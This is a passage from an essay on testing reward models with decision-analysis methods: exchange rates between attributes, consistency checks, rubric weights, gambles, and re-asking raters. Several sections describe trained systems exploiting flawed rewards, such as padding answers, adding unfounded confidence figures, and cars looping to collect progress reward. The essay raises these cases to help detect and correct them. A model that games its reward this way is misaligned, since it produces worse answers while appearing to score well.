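With three attributes, the analyst can also test whether the exchange rates agree with each other. If one unit of A is worth 2 units of B, and one unit of B is worth 3 units of C, then one unit of A should be worth 6 units of C. The analyst asks for the A-to-C rate separately and compares it with 6.

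Suppose the person says that one unit of A is worth 4 units of C. She would then be willing to swap 6 units of C for 2 of B, those 2 for 1 of A, and that unit of A for 4 of C. Each swap seems fair to her, but she ends up with 2 fewer units of C and nothing in return. Some mismatch is normal because people's answers are approximate. If each of three answers is typically off by 20% and the errors are independent, the combined error is about 35%. Noise could therefore easily explain getting 6 instead of 4, though getting 6 instead of 1 would need some other explanation.

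A linear reward always passes this check. If the reward is aA + bB + cC, one unit of A is worth a/b units of B, and one unit of B is worth b/c units of C. Multiplying these rates cancels b and gives a/c, the direct rate between A and C. This is true for any weights, including random ones. The slopes of a curved reward cancel in the same way at any given response.

Passing the chained check therefore doesn't show whether a linear reward is right, but the check can still test the human answers before a developer fits a reward to them. A linear reward fitted to the answers 2, 3 and 4 has to compromise, for instance on 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58. The first two of these rates multiply to give the third, but none of them matches the person's answers, so the fitted model looks more coherent than its data.

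The check can also test the edits used to measure exchange rates. Suppose someone measures a reward model's exchange rates among three attributes, using a fresh set of edited responses for each pair, and the first-to-third rate doesn't equal the first-to-second rate times the second-to-third rate. Because the scores come from a single function, the edits must have changed something else or the reward must be nonlinear between the levels tested.

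### Figures that people can recognize

Few people can judge whether a weight of 0.5 on safety is right, but many have some idea of what a society should spend to prevent a death. In a master's thesis on decisions at a nuclear power plant, Outten (2004) calculated the "value of a life" implied by a decision maker's weights on cost, health and safety, as a "sanity check" on those weights. Outten also proposed adding such checks to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for assessing plant operators.

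Suppose a manager gives equal weights to cost, which ranges from $0 to $100 million, and safety, which ranges from 0 to 20 deaths. Avoiding all 20 deaths is then worth $100 million, or $5 million each. If the plans differ by at most 2 deaths and the manager keeps the same weights for this narrower range, each death avoided is worth $50 million. A manager who accepts the first figure but rejects the second probably set the weights without thinking about the range.

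The same calculation would have caught the mistake with the cars. With no adjustment, the three attributes on which the Accord is better have a total weight of 0.3, while $200 has a weight of 0.7. The Accord's advantages are therefore together worth 0.3/0.7 × $200, or about $86. A buyer who sees that figure will probably say better fuel economy, performance and style are worth more.

Ratings also imply exchange rates between attributes. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, gives the example of asking people to rate how attractive they find paying $100 to reduce their annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Anyone who finds this offer just worth taking values a prevented death at $100 × 100,000, or $10 million. Baron adds that such ratings are useful only if the trade-offs do not depend on irrelevant factors such as the range of values presented. The same problem affects reward models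 trained on ratings, since a rater who has just read ten very long answers may penalize length differently from one who has read ten short ones.

### Exchange rates in a reward model

To find a reward model's exchange rate between two attributes, a tester can edit a response to change one attribute by a known amount, record the change in reward, do the same for the second attribute, and divide one change in reward by the other. The tester then asks raters whether they accept that rate.

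Suppose a reward model's score rises by 0.8 when one more fact in ten is correct, and by 0.1 for every 100 extra words. Adding 800 words then raises the score as much as getting one more fact in ten right. Multiplying every score by five would change both increases but not this exchange rate, so a tester can compare exchange rates between reward models whose scores are on different scales.

Having raters choose between two answers is a stronger test of an exchange rate than asking them whether 800 more words make up for one more error in ten facts. If a reward model gives equal scores to a 300-word answer with nine of ten facts right and a 1,100-word answer with eight of ten right, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that half the raters will choose each. If 85% choose the shorter, more accurate answer, the model's exchange rate between length and accuracy doesn't match their preferences.

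A second comparison shows where the model went wrong. Suppose raters see a 300-word answer and a 1,100-word answer that are equally accurate, and 60% choose the shorter. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 85% implies a gap of 1.73 in favor of the accurate answer, and the 60% implies that the extra 800 words lower an answer's score by 0.41, which leaves about 1.32 for the extra accuracy. The reward model undervalues accuracy somewhat, but its worse error is that it rewards length. Raters would penalize length, so for them no number of extra words could make up for the missing fact.

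An optimizer will raise the reward by changing whichever attribute is easier to change. The system may lack the knowledge to correct a fact, but any language model can write another 800 words. The tester should measure the exchange rate from several starting points, since the reward may rise steeply between 100 and 300 words and level off after 1,000.

Researchers have measured how single attributes affect reward models' scores, as the next part describes. A further step, proposed by analogy with decision analysis, is to convert those effects into exchange rates and ask raters to accept or reject them.

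### Changing one attribute at a time

As in the dominance check, the main difficulty is that rewriting a response to change one attribute usually changes others. If correcting a fact also adds 200 words, the reward in the example rises by 1.0 instead of 0.8, and the tester wrongly concludes that a tenth of accuracy is worth 1,000 words.

The simplest remedy is to measure the side effects and subtract them:

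| Edit | Accuracy | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one fact in ten | +0.1 | +200 words | +1.0 |
| Add filler | 0 | +300 words | +0.3 |

The second edit shows that 100 words are worth 0.1, so 0.2 of the first increase came from length and 0.8 from accuracy. This correction works for side effects the tester can count, but not for those nobody thought to measure, such as a change in tone.

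*RATE* (Reber et al., 2024) estimates the causal effect of an attribute on reward using a method that addresses unmeasured side effects. A language model rewrites each response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The tester compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

Suppose a confident answer scores 2.0. The rewriter makes it hesitant, which lowers the score by 0.6, but also tidies the prose, which raises it by 0.5, so the hesitant version scores 1.9. Comparing it with the original suggests that confidence adds only 0.1. Rewriting the hesitant version to be confident again gives 2.5, because the prose stays tidy. The two rewrites differ by 0.6, which is the true effect of confidence.

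The double rewrite removes only the changes that the rewriter makes whichever way it is editing. If the rewriter adds words when it makes an answer more accurate and cuts them when it makes an answer less accurate, the two rewrites still differ in length, and the tester still has to subtract the effect of length.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) uses edited responses to train reward models. A language model identifies the attributes that determine quality for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then improves or worsens an answer on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers acknowledge that these edits are imperfect and that changing clarity, for example, may also change length. So they also match pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Because neither answer is useful for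 that question, the reward model learns to ignore differences in length or style.

This method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% and improved best-of-n selection. But its labels record only which version is better, not by how much, so a model trained this way could prefer the accurate version of every answer and still give 800 extra words enough reward to offset a loss of a tenth in accuracy.

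In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one response above another, and tested each explanation by editing both responses. For example, if the reward model favors a friendly opening, adding one to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Before the responses are edited, another language model checks that the behavior named in the explanation is clearly present in one response and absent or much weaker in the other, and quotes the relevant passages. The rewriter then changes those passages and as little else as possible.

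Explanations often failed this test. At best, 48% of the trained explainer's proposals had the predicted effect in both directions. For the same reward model, the rate was 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for a method that chose from a fixed list of attributes. A developer who simply asks a capable language model which attributes a reward model favors will therefore get many plausible wrong answers. Some failures may be due to poor edits rather than poor explanations, and the success rate doesn't separate the two.

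From 50 pairs of responses scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six behaviors that could raise the score without improving the answer:

- padding the answer with repetition
- using more formal or technical language
- restating details from the user's question
- adding related topics that the user did not ask about
- using more assertive wording
- adding precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

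In their example of the last of these, the original answer gives a model's expected accuracy as around 70%, and the rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will be close to that. Nothing in the question supports the added figure. A well-founded margin of error would be useful in another answer, so people have to judge whether the behavior deserves its reward.

He and colleagues then added such behaviors to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep rejecting them. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted examples account for less than a third of the improvement. Accuracy on a general test, JudgeBench, fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%. They reported whether each edit moved the score in the expected direction, but calculating how many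 padded sentences make up for a factual error would require the size of each movement.

### How developers set rubric weights

A rubric's points set the exchange rates between its criteria, so the medical rubric treats a drug warning as worth five criteria like plain wording. Developers can set these points in several ways, and the most direct is to ask a language model. In *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o is given a question and its list of criteria, and it weights each criterion by relevance and importance so that the weights add up to 1. When Fischer asked people a similar question, their weights hardly changed with the attributes' ranges.

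Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, instead have a language model compare two criteria at a time and say which matters more for the prompt. They ask in both orders and treat the criteria as equal if the answers disagree. Each clear answer means that one criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight, for example twice as much. They then apply the chained check:

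(A relative to C) = (A relative to B) × (B relative to C)

If the preferred criterion in each pair always counts as twice as important as the other, even sensible answers are somewhat inconsistent. When A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the first two answers imply that A should have four times C's weight, but the third gives it only twice C's weight. A standard index of inconsistency, which is 0 for perfectly consistent answers, is 0.03 in this case, and the resulting weights are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If C beats A instead, the answers form a cycle, the index rises to 0.25, and all three criteria get the same weight. When the inconsistency exceeds a threshold, the language model is shown its earlier answers and reasons and compares every pair again, and Yang and colleagues keep the new answers only if they are more consistent.

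They tested the weights on six benchmarks of paired responses. On all six, their method picked the preferred response more often than equal weights did, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The check and revision accounted for about 0.75 points of this, with no gain on one benchmark and 1.4 points on another. This is some evidence that repairing inconsistent trade-offs makes a score more accurate. However, the researchers chose the threshold separately for each benchmark, and reviewing the comparisons again might have helped even without the consistency test.

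Training with these weights also improved a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more than training with equal weights did. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for response length, rose from 16.7% before training to 23.5% with these weights and 19.1% with equal weights.

Yang and colleagues ask a language model, instead of people, which criterion is more important, and they don't mention ranges. Ranges matter less for a pass/fail criterion, because the swing always runs from failing to passing. They still matter if failures can differ in severity. For example, a response can fail "gives the correct dose" by omitting the dose or by giving a fatal one. For a swing question, a person would read a description of a response that fails every criterion, including what each failure looks like, and choose which failure to correct first. This use of swing weighting for rubrics is still a proposal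 by analogy.

A second range problem arises when a judge separates good responses from bad ones by different margins on different criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* found that rescaling the scores to make these margins equal made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because rescaling magnifies noise. If noise typically shifts the judge's scores by 0.1, stretching a margin of 0.2 to 1 increases that shift to 0.5.

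Limiting how far any single criterion could move the total worked better, at 77.2%. The study also compared the benchmark's official importance weights with equal weights in ten settings. The official weights gave more correct rankings in four, fewer in four, and the same number in two. This is weak evidence against importance weights, because the study defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response met, which treats all criteria as equally important.

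### Trade-offs that people refuse

Some people refuse to give an exchange rate. A rater may say that no improvement in style could make up for instructions that would help someone build a weapon, and may object to being asked. Requiring such a rater to answer a trade-off probe could produce a meaningless number.

People may also refuse a trade-off because the question is hard. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, argues that reluctance to face difficult trade-offs is one reason many local and national policies on environmental risk fail. He gives six reasons why the trade-offs are difficult and offers techniques for dealing with each, with examples of successful use. A tester can distinguish this kind of refusal from a firm limit by making the trade more extreme. Someone who says that no amount of clarity makes up for a factual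 error might still prefer a readable answer with one wrong date to an accurate one that nobody can follow. That person has a high exchange rate, while someone who rejects every version of the weapons trade has set a limit.

A real limit on how much one attribute can make up for another is evidence against the weighted sum, which always allows compensation. If the sum adds 0.1 for every 100 words and subtracts 10 for a safety violation, 10,000 words would make up for the violation. Capping the credit for length at 0.5 would prevent this.

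Developers can also build the refusal into the reward as a gate. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed "pitfall" cancels the credit for the final answer and every other criterion.

Setting the strictness of a gate still involves a trade-off. Suppose a stricter setting would catch 3 more violations in every 10,000 responses but reject 120 more sound ones. A developer who keeps the looser setting accepts one extra violation for every 40 sound responses saved. The developer can ask the people who refused to trade safety against helpfulness whether they accept that ratio, but must choose a setting even if they don't answer.

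## Gambles and the scale of the reward

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a system to take foolish risks, because training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Scores are ordinal if only their order is meaningful, like places in a race, and cardinal if the gaps between them are meaningful too, like finishing times. Analysts get cardinal scores by asking people about gambles, and the same questions can test whether the gaps between a reward model's scores are the right size.

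### Why the order of the scores is not enough

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight λ also uses the gaps, because ideally it multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(gap/λ). Suppose a system starts with a 10% chance of writing response A and a 90% chance of writing response B, and λ is 1:

| Reward gap in A's favor | Odds of A multiplied by | New chance of A |
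|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 69% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |

Gaps of 1 and 3 both mean that A is better, but the trained system still usually writes B when the gap is 1 and A when it is 3.

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so the developer can adjust the overall scale by changing λ, but not the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) explain in *The Sign Estimator* that two rewards that rank responses in the same order lead to the same trained system if there is no penalty, but generally not if there is one, even when the developer can choose a different λ for each. For example, if three responses are equally likely at the start and λ = 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give them final chances of 9%, 24% and 67%. Rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2 give 7%, 44% and 49%, and no value of λ would make them produce the first set of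 chances.

The gaps between rewards matter even without a penalty when a system can't tell whether its answer will be right. Suppose a correct answer earns 10, a wrong one 0, and "I'm not sure" 6. Training averages the reward over questions that look alike to the system, so it favors answering only when the chance of being right is above 60%. If "I'm not sure" earned 1 instead, the three responses would rank in the same order, but training would favor answering whenever the chance was above 10%.

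A system also has to do well on some prompts at the expense of others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine which trade-offs to make. The proof uses two versions of a system that differ on two prompts. Say the first version gives the better medical answer and the second writes the better limerick. One developer cares more about the medical answer and another cares more about the limerick, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better, so their comparison data are identical. Any method that uses only these data will pick the same version for both developers and be wrong for one of them, however many comparisons they supply.

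Whitfill and Slocum also looked for such trade-offs in a real training run. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 examples that were not in the training data. The average loss fell, but the loss was higher than at the start on 27% of the examples.

The proof assumes that people never make mistakes in their comparisons, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula relies on those mistakes to infer the size of a gap in reward.

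### What a Bradley-Terry gap measures

A Bradley-Terry gap measures how reliably raters choose one response over another, not how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare removing an obvious spelling error to replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the formula gives both improvements the same large gap.

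A trivial improvement gets a larger reward gap than a serious one if raters agree more about the trivial one. Suppose 99% of raters choose the response without the spelling error, but only 70% choose the safe medical answer because the others miss the mistake in the unsafe one. The gaps are ln(99/1) = 4.6 for spelling and ln(70/30) = 0.85 for safety, so fixing the spelling raises the reward more than five times as much. Developers seldom know these percentages. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so a reward model has to infer the gap from similar pairs.

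Pooling different people's choices can even give the worse response the higher score. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer A by 1 unit and the other 30% strongly prefer B. If the second group prefers B by 100 units, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group almost never does. A then wins 51% of comparisons and gets a slightly higher reward, although choosing A leaves users 29 units worse off on average than choosing B.

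Aouad and colleagues show how this happens when rewards are weighted sums of normally distributed features. The fitted weights are an average of the users' own weights, with each user counted in proportion to their average value of q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the user picks the first response. This product is 0.25 when a user is undecided about a pair and about 0.01 when the user is 99% sure, so users with the strongest preferences have the least influence.

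Their alternative, the sign estimator, replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with one that counts only how often the reward model picks the preferred option. They tested it on 200 AI personas built from real people's survey answers. Disagreement with the personas' average preferences fell from about 12% to 8%. If individual tastes vary symmetrically around the average, the method recovers the order of the average utilities. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, it also recovers the relative sizes of the gaps between those utilities, but it does not determine them for more flexible rewards.

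### Fixing the scale with gambles

Analysts use gambles to place outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, as Keeney did with Nair's retained earnings. The analyst can vary the sure outcome while keeping the gamble fixed, which gives a certainty equivalent, or vary the chance of the better result while keeping the outcomes fixed, which gives an indifference probability. A sure outcome has utility p if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst.

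Suppose a reader values an answer by how many of its ten facts are correct. An analyst offers her a coin flip between an answer with none correct and an answer with all ten correct, and the reader says that four correct for certain would be just as good. If none correct has a utility of 0 and all ten correct has a utility of 1, four correct has a utility of 0.5. The coin flip averages five correct facts, so she would accept one fewer to avoid the risk. Analysts call this difference the risk premium.

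The two methods can check each other, as they did when Keeney asked Nair an extra question. The analyst asks the reader what chance of ten correct facts, with none correct otherwise, would be as good as four for certain. Her earlier answers imply 50%, so if she says 70%, her answers conflict.

More answers of the same type can also help. In *Simplified Assessment of Single and Multi-Attribute Utility Functions* (1985), Klein, Moskowitz and colleagues sort utility curves into eight general shapes, according to where the person avoids or seeks risk and how this changes. Three certainty equivalents are enough to pick a shape, and any further answers test it. Their computer program looks for a curve that satisfies all the answers about risk. If it finds none, either the answers conflict or the person's curve has some other shape.

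Written responses are harder to assess this way because they don't lie on a numerical scale that an analyst can adjust until the person is indifferent. Indifference probabilities need only three responses, and analysts can check them against each other. *The Multiattribute Utility Tree* describes how to calculate the utility of a complicated outcome by multiplying and adding such probabilities. Suppose a person finds a cautious answer as good as a 90% chance of a good answer and a 10% chance of a harmful one. She finds the good answer as good as an 80% chance of an excellent answer and a 20% chance of the harmful one. She should then find the cautious answer as good as a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of the excellent answer and a 28% chance of the harmful one, and the analyst can ask her directly whether she does. A scalar reward model always passes this check because its score gaps cancel, so the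 check is useful only for testing the person's judgments.

### Why the two methods disagree

People usually fail the cross-check between the two methods. In four related experiments covering gains and losses, Hershey and Schoemaker (*Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, 1985) asked the same people for a certainty equivalent and then for the matching probability, or the reverse. The probability questions gave systematically higher utilities, according to Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, 2005).

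Probability distortion alone cannot explain the result, although people do distort probabilities, for instance by giving too much weight to small ones. Both questions should lead to the same gamble, so a person who distorted its probability in the same way each time would still give matching answers. Hershey and Schoemaker proposed that people treat whatever stays fixed as their starting point. In the probability question the sure outcome stays fixed, so people see the gamble as a possible gain or loss from there. Losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, so people demand a higher chance of winning to compensate.

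Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a way to remove the effect of probabilities. Their trade-off method compares two gambles that depend on the same event. In one experiment, people chose between investments whose returns, in thousands, depended on an election:

| | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
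| Common investment | 80 | 100 |
| New investment | 10 | Y |

Each person chose the value of Y that made the investments equally good. If p is the chance that candidate 2 wins, then:

p × [u(Y) − u(100)] = (1 − p) × [u(80) − u(10)]

The experimenters then replaced the 100 with the person's own Y and asked for a new Y. The right-hand side was the same as before, so the second step had to add as much utility as the first. Nobody needed to know p, as long as each person treated it the same way throughout. For 13 finance researchers, the average answers were 215, 345, 503 and 709, so each equal step in utility took a larger increase in money than the one before.

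These steps divide the range from the starting amount to the last answer into quarters of utility, so the indifference probabilities for the three amounts in between should be 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Wakker and Deneffe asked for these probabilities in the money experiment and in a similar one about years of life after an operation:

| Utility from the trade-off method | Average indifference probability, money | Average indifference probability, years of life |
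|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.358 | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 0.563 | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 0.793 | 0.875 |

All six averages were too high, especially for years of life. Certainty equivalents were closer to the trade-off results. The two did not differ significantly for money, but for life the average certainty equivalent of a coin flip was 15.2 years, compared with 17.0 by the trade-off method.

The trade-off method has weaknesses. It takes more questions, and because each answer becomes part of the next question, an early mistake affects everything after it. Wakker and Deneffe could use the answers of only 41 of the 54 people in the life experiment. They also always asked the probability questions last, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the differences.

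Another approach is to ask the usual questions and correct the answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, kept expected utility as the standard for a good decision, but used prospect theory, a theory of how people actually choose, to interpret their answers. The 2005 study by Bleichrodt and other colleagues restates the correction for a stated indifference probability p:

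corrected utility = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p)]

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights people give to the chances of a gain and a loss, and 2.25 is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. The formula for both weights is:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Typical values of γ are 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A stated probability of 0.90 then has a gain weight of 0.71, and the remaining 0.10 has a loss weight of 0.17. The corrected utility is 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or about 0.65. A stated probability of 0.50 gives a corrected utility of 0.29.

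The utility of a coin flip's certainty equivalent needs a smaller correction, from 0.50 to 0.42, if people take the worst outcome as their starting point. Together, the two corrections predict the reader's inconsistency over the ten facts. Her certainty equivalent for a coin flip is an outcome with a utility of 0.42, but when the analyst asks for that outcome's matching probability, she says about 70%.

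The corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods in the 2001 experiment, but later evidence is mixed. In the 2005 study, 65 economics students valued health states by five methods, and prospect theory fitted the answers best. It improved on expected utility when one option was certain, but not when people compared two gambles. The correction changes Wakker and Deneffe's averages for years of life to 0.31, 0.42 and 0.61, which brings the first two closer to the expected values but moves the third slightly further away.

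Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility did well at describing choices away from certainty but failed near certainty for about 40% of people. The paper strongly rejected the probability weights of prospect theory, on which the correction depends.

These results favor questions without a sure option. In *Lottery Equivalents*, McCord and de Neufville (1986) proposed comparing gambles with other gambles. An analyst might ask what chance r of the best outcome is as good as a 35% chance of a middling outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise in both gambles. The utility of the middling outcome is r/0.35, so an answer of 28% gives 0.8. However, an error of one percentage point in r changes the utility by almost 0.03, which is too coarse for safety questions where the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 matters.

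### Driving rewards that ranked a crash above parking

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used gambles to test published reward functions. They surveyed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and studied ten of them closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward of a complete trip.

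The first comparison, which involved no gamble, was between a car that stayed parked and one that drove successfully until it crashed halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher total. This can happen when the reward for progress outweighs the penalty for crashing. For example, if each kilometer adds 1 and a crash subtracts 3, a 10 km trip that ends in a crash halfway totals 2, while staying parked totals 0.

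Knox and colleagues then compared the parked car with a gamble between a successful trip and a crash. Suppose staying parked earns 0, a successful trip earns 1 and a crash earns −9. The indifference probability p is the chance of success at which driving has the same expected reward as parking:

0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−9)

This gives p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. To make the result easier to judge, they converted it into distance, counting half a trip for the one that ends in a crash:

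km per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of a trip

With 10 km trips, this is 9.5 × 10 = 95 km. Training on this reward would favor driving over parking for any car that crashed less often than once every 95 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. They took the rate of police-reported collisions per kilometer for drivers of that age, the highest of any age group, and multiplied it by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards ranked driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world standards should not apply to it.

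The penalties would have to be very large to meet a realistic standard. If a successful 10 km trip earns a reward of 1, a limit of one crash per 500,000 km requires a crash penalty of about 50,000.

One objection is that such a penalty would stop the car from learning to drive. A beginner crashes so often that it would learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that the developer can start with a car that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and gradually raise it to its true value. They add that a permanently lenient penalty is a poor solution, because the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. The true reward describes what people want from driving, which does not change as the car improves. They do not show that training with realistic penalties works in practice, and leave this for later research.

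Eight of the research teams explained how they chose their rewards, and all eight used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car drove acceptably. This process can miss a badly scaled reward if the car never finds the behavior that the reward favors. Knox and colleagues warn that the resulting reward may suit only the algorithm and conditions under which it was tuned. They also suspect that developers train longer once they have settled on a reward, which would give the car more time to exploit the reward's errors.

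The comparison of trips and the gamble are two of eight checks in the paper. Two others can also show that a reward is faulty:

- It rewards a way of driving instead of the result, for instance by giving points for staying in the center of the lane, with no guarantee that this is harmless. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving.
- It has a loophole that a trained car exploits, such as driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly.

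The remaining four are warning signs: a missing attribute such as passenger comfort, two attributes that count the same harm, adjustment by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

Knox and colleagues also found a problem by considering gambles when they tried to design a reward themselves. An obvious measure of progress is the fraction of the route completed. One car service always drops passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% on this measure, but the researchers would prefer the second service for their own commutes. They favor the gamble over the sure outcome because half a journey has much less than half the value of a whole one.

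### A gamble test for a language-model reward

Knox and colleagues suggested that their checks could also help to evaluate learned rewards. For a reward model that scores text, a tester could take a parent's question about a child's dose of a painkiller and write three responses. The excellent one gives the correct dose with clear instructions, the cautious one tells the parent to ask a pharmacist, and the harmful one gives a dangerous dose. The scores imply this indifference probability:

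p = [r(cautious) − r(harmful)] / [r(excellent) − r(harmful)]

If the excellent, cautious and harmful responses score 4, 2 and −3, then p is 5/7, or about 0.71. A system trained on these scores would score higher on average by giving a dose than by being cautious, as long as fewer than about 29% of its doses were dangerous. Adding a constant to all three scores or doubling them leaves p unchanged, so a tester can compare p across prompts and reward models even though the raw scores are not comparable.

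The tester would then ask people how likely the excellent answer must be for them to prefer the gamble to the cautious answer. Suppose they say 99%. The correction from prospect theory would lower this to a utility of about 0.91, which means accepting a 9% risk of a dangerous dose instead of 1%. The tester should ask people whether they accept the 9% risk, because they may have meant the stricter 1% limit. Both 0.99 and 0.91 are well above 0.71, so the reward model allows too much risk either way.

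Correcting this with more comparisons would be difficult. If the excellent and cautious scores stay at 4 and 2, an indifference probability of 0.99 requires a harmful score of −196, which is 198 below the cautious one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 10 already means raters choose the cautious answer 99.995% of the time, and no realistic number of comparisons could distinguish that gap from one of 198. The developer would have to set the penalty from people's answers about gambles, or use a gate that rejects dangerous doses.

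Knox and colleagues tested hand-written driving rewards. For language-model rewards, the gamble test has so far only been proposed, by analogy, and Whitfill and Slocum mention ratings based on lottery choices only as an idea for future work.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Money can measure the size of a gap without gambles. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every effect of driving, including safety, in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

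Whitfill and Slocum collected similar judgments for chatbot responses. They showed people two responses and asked for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five people judged more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The value was high (6.34) for a pair with a full answer about data structures and a reply containing only an error code, and low (0.13) for a pair with two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

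To use these amounts, they replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with the squared difference between the reward gap and the stated amount. If someone would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the target gap is five times as large for the first. They applied this loss to DPO and compared the result with ordinary DPO.

In one experiment, people compared two simple systems that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which system they preferred overall. The payment-based method picked a system at least as good as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment-based method did so 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

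Whitfill and Slocum also trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on each kind of data. They measured how often it favored the response that people preferred, using pairs it had not seen:

| Test pairs | Ordinary DPO | DPO with payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
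| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The payments hardly changed how often the model was right overall, but they made it right more often on pairs that people cared about. In a third experiment, with simulated preferences, the new method achieved a 50% higher average reward. However, the simulated labels gave the exact size of every gap, and human answers are much less precise, so this result shows how useful perfect cardinal data would be.

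The payments were hypothetical, and the labelers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples. Whitfill and Slocum also propose dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable. This stops a person with large amounts from dominating, but it hides any real difference in how much people care.

Willingness to pay measures how much better one sure outcome is than another, so it may not predict how people choose between gambles. A tester could check this with the painkiller responses. Suppose someone would pay $18 to replace the harmful answer with the cautious one, and $2 to replace the cautious answer with the excellent one. If these amounts are also utilities, the person should be indifferent between getting the cautious answer for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance (18/20) of the excellent answer and a 10% chance of the harmful one.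 If the person instead demands a 99% chance of the excellent answer, maximizing a reward fitted to the payments would allow up to a 10% risk of harm, when the person accepts only 1%. This check is also a proposal by analogy.

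## Asking the same people again

The labelers who put prices on chatbot improvements for Whitfill and Slocum agreed with each other about 67% of the time. They may have disagreed because they held different views or because each was unsure. Re-elicitation, which means asking the same person the same questions again, can help distinguish these explanations, since a labeler who is unsure is more likely to change their answers than one with a settled view.

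### Steady disagreement and wavering

A 60–40 split in favor of response A gives the same reward gap whether the raters hold steady but opposing views or each pick A six times in ten. Asking the same raters again separates the two cases. Raters with steady views repeat their answers, while a rater who picks A six times in ten gives the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

If raters disagree with each other but each is consistent, a model that knew which rater was answering could predict every label. The developer could then train separate models for different groups, or decide openly whose view should count. If each rater wavers, knowing who is answering doesn't help, and no model can be expected to predict more than 60% of the labels. Hiring more raters would not show which is happening. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points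 out that the most widely used preference datasets cannot show it either, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

### The limit on accuracy

Suppose a rater has a stable view of every pair, and each answer matches that view with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Two answers to the same question agree if both match the view or both miss it:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

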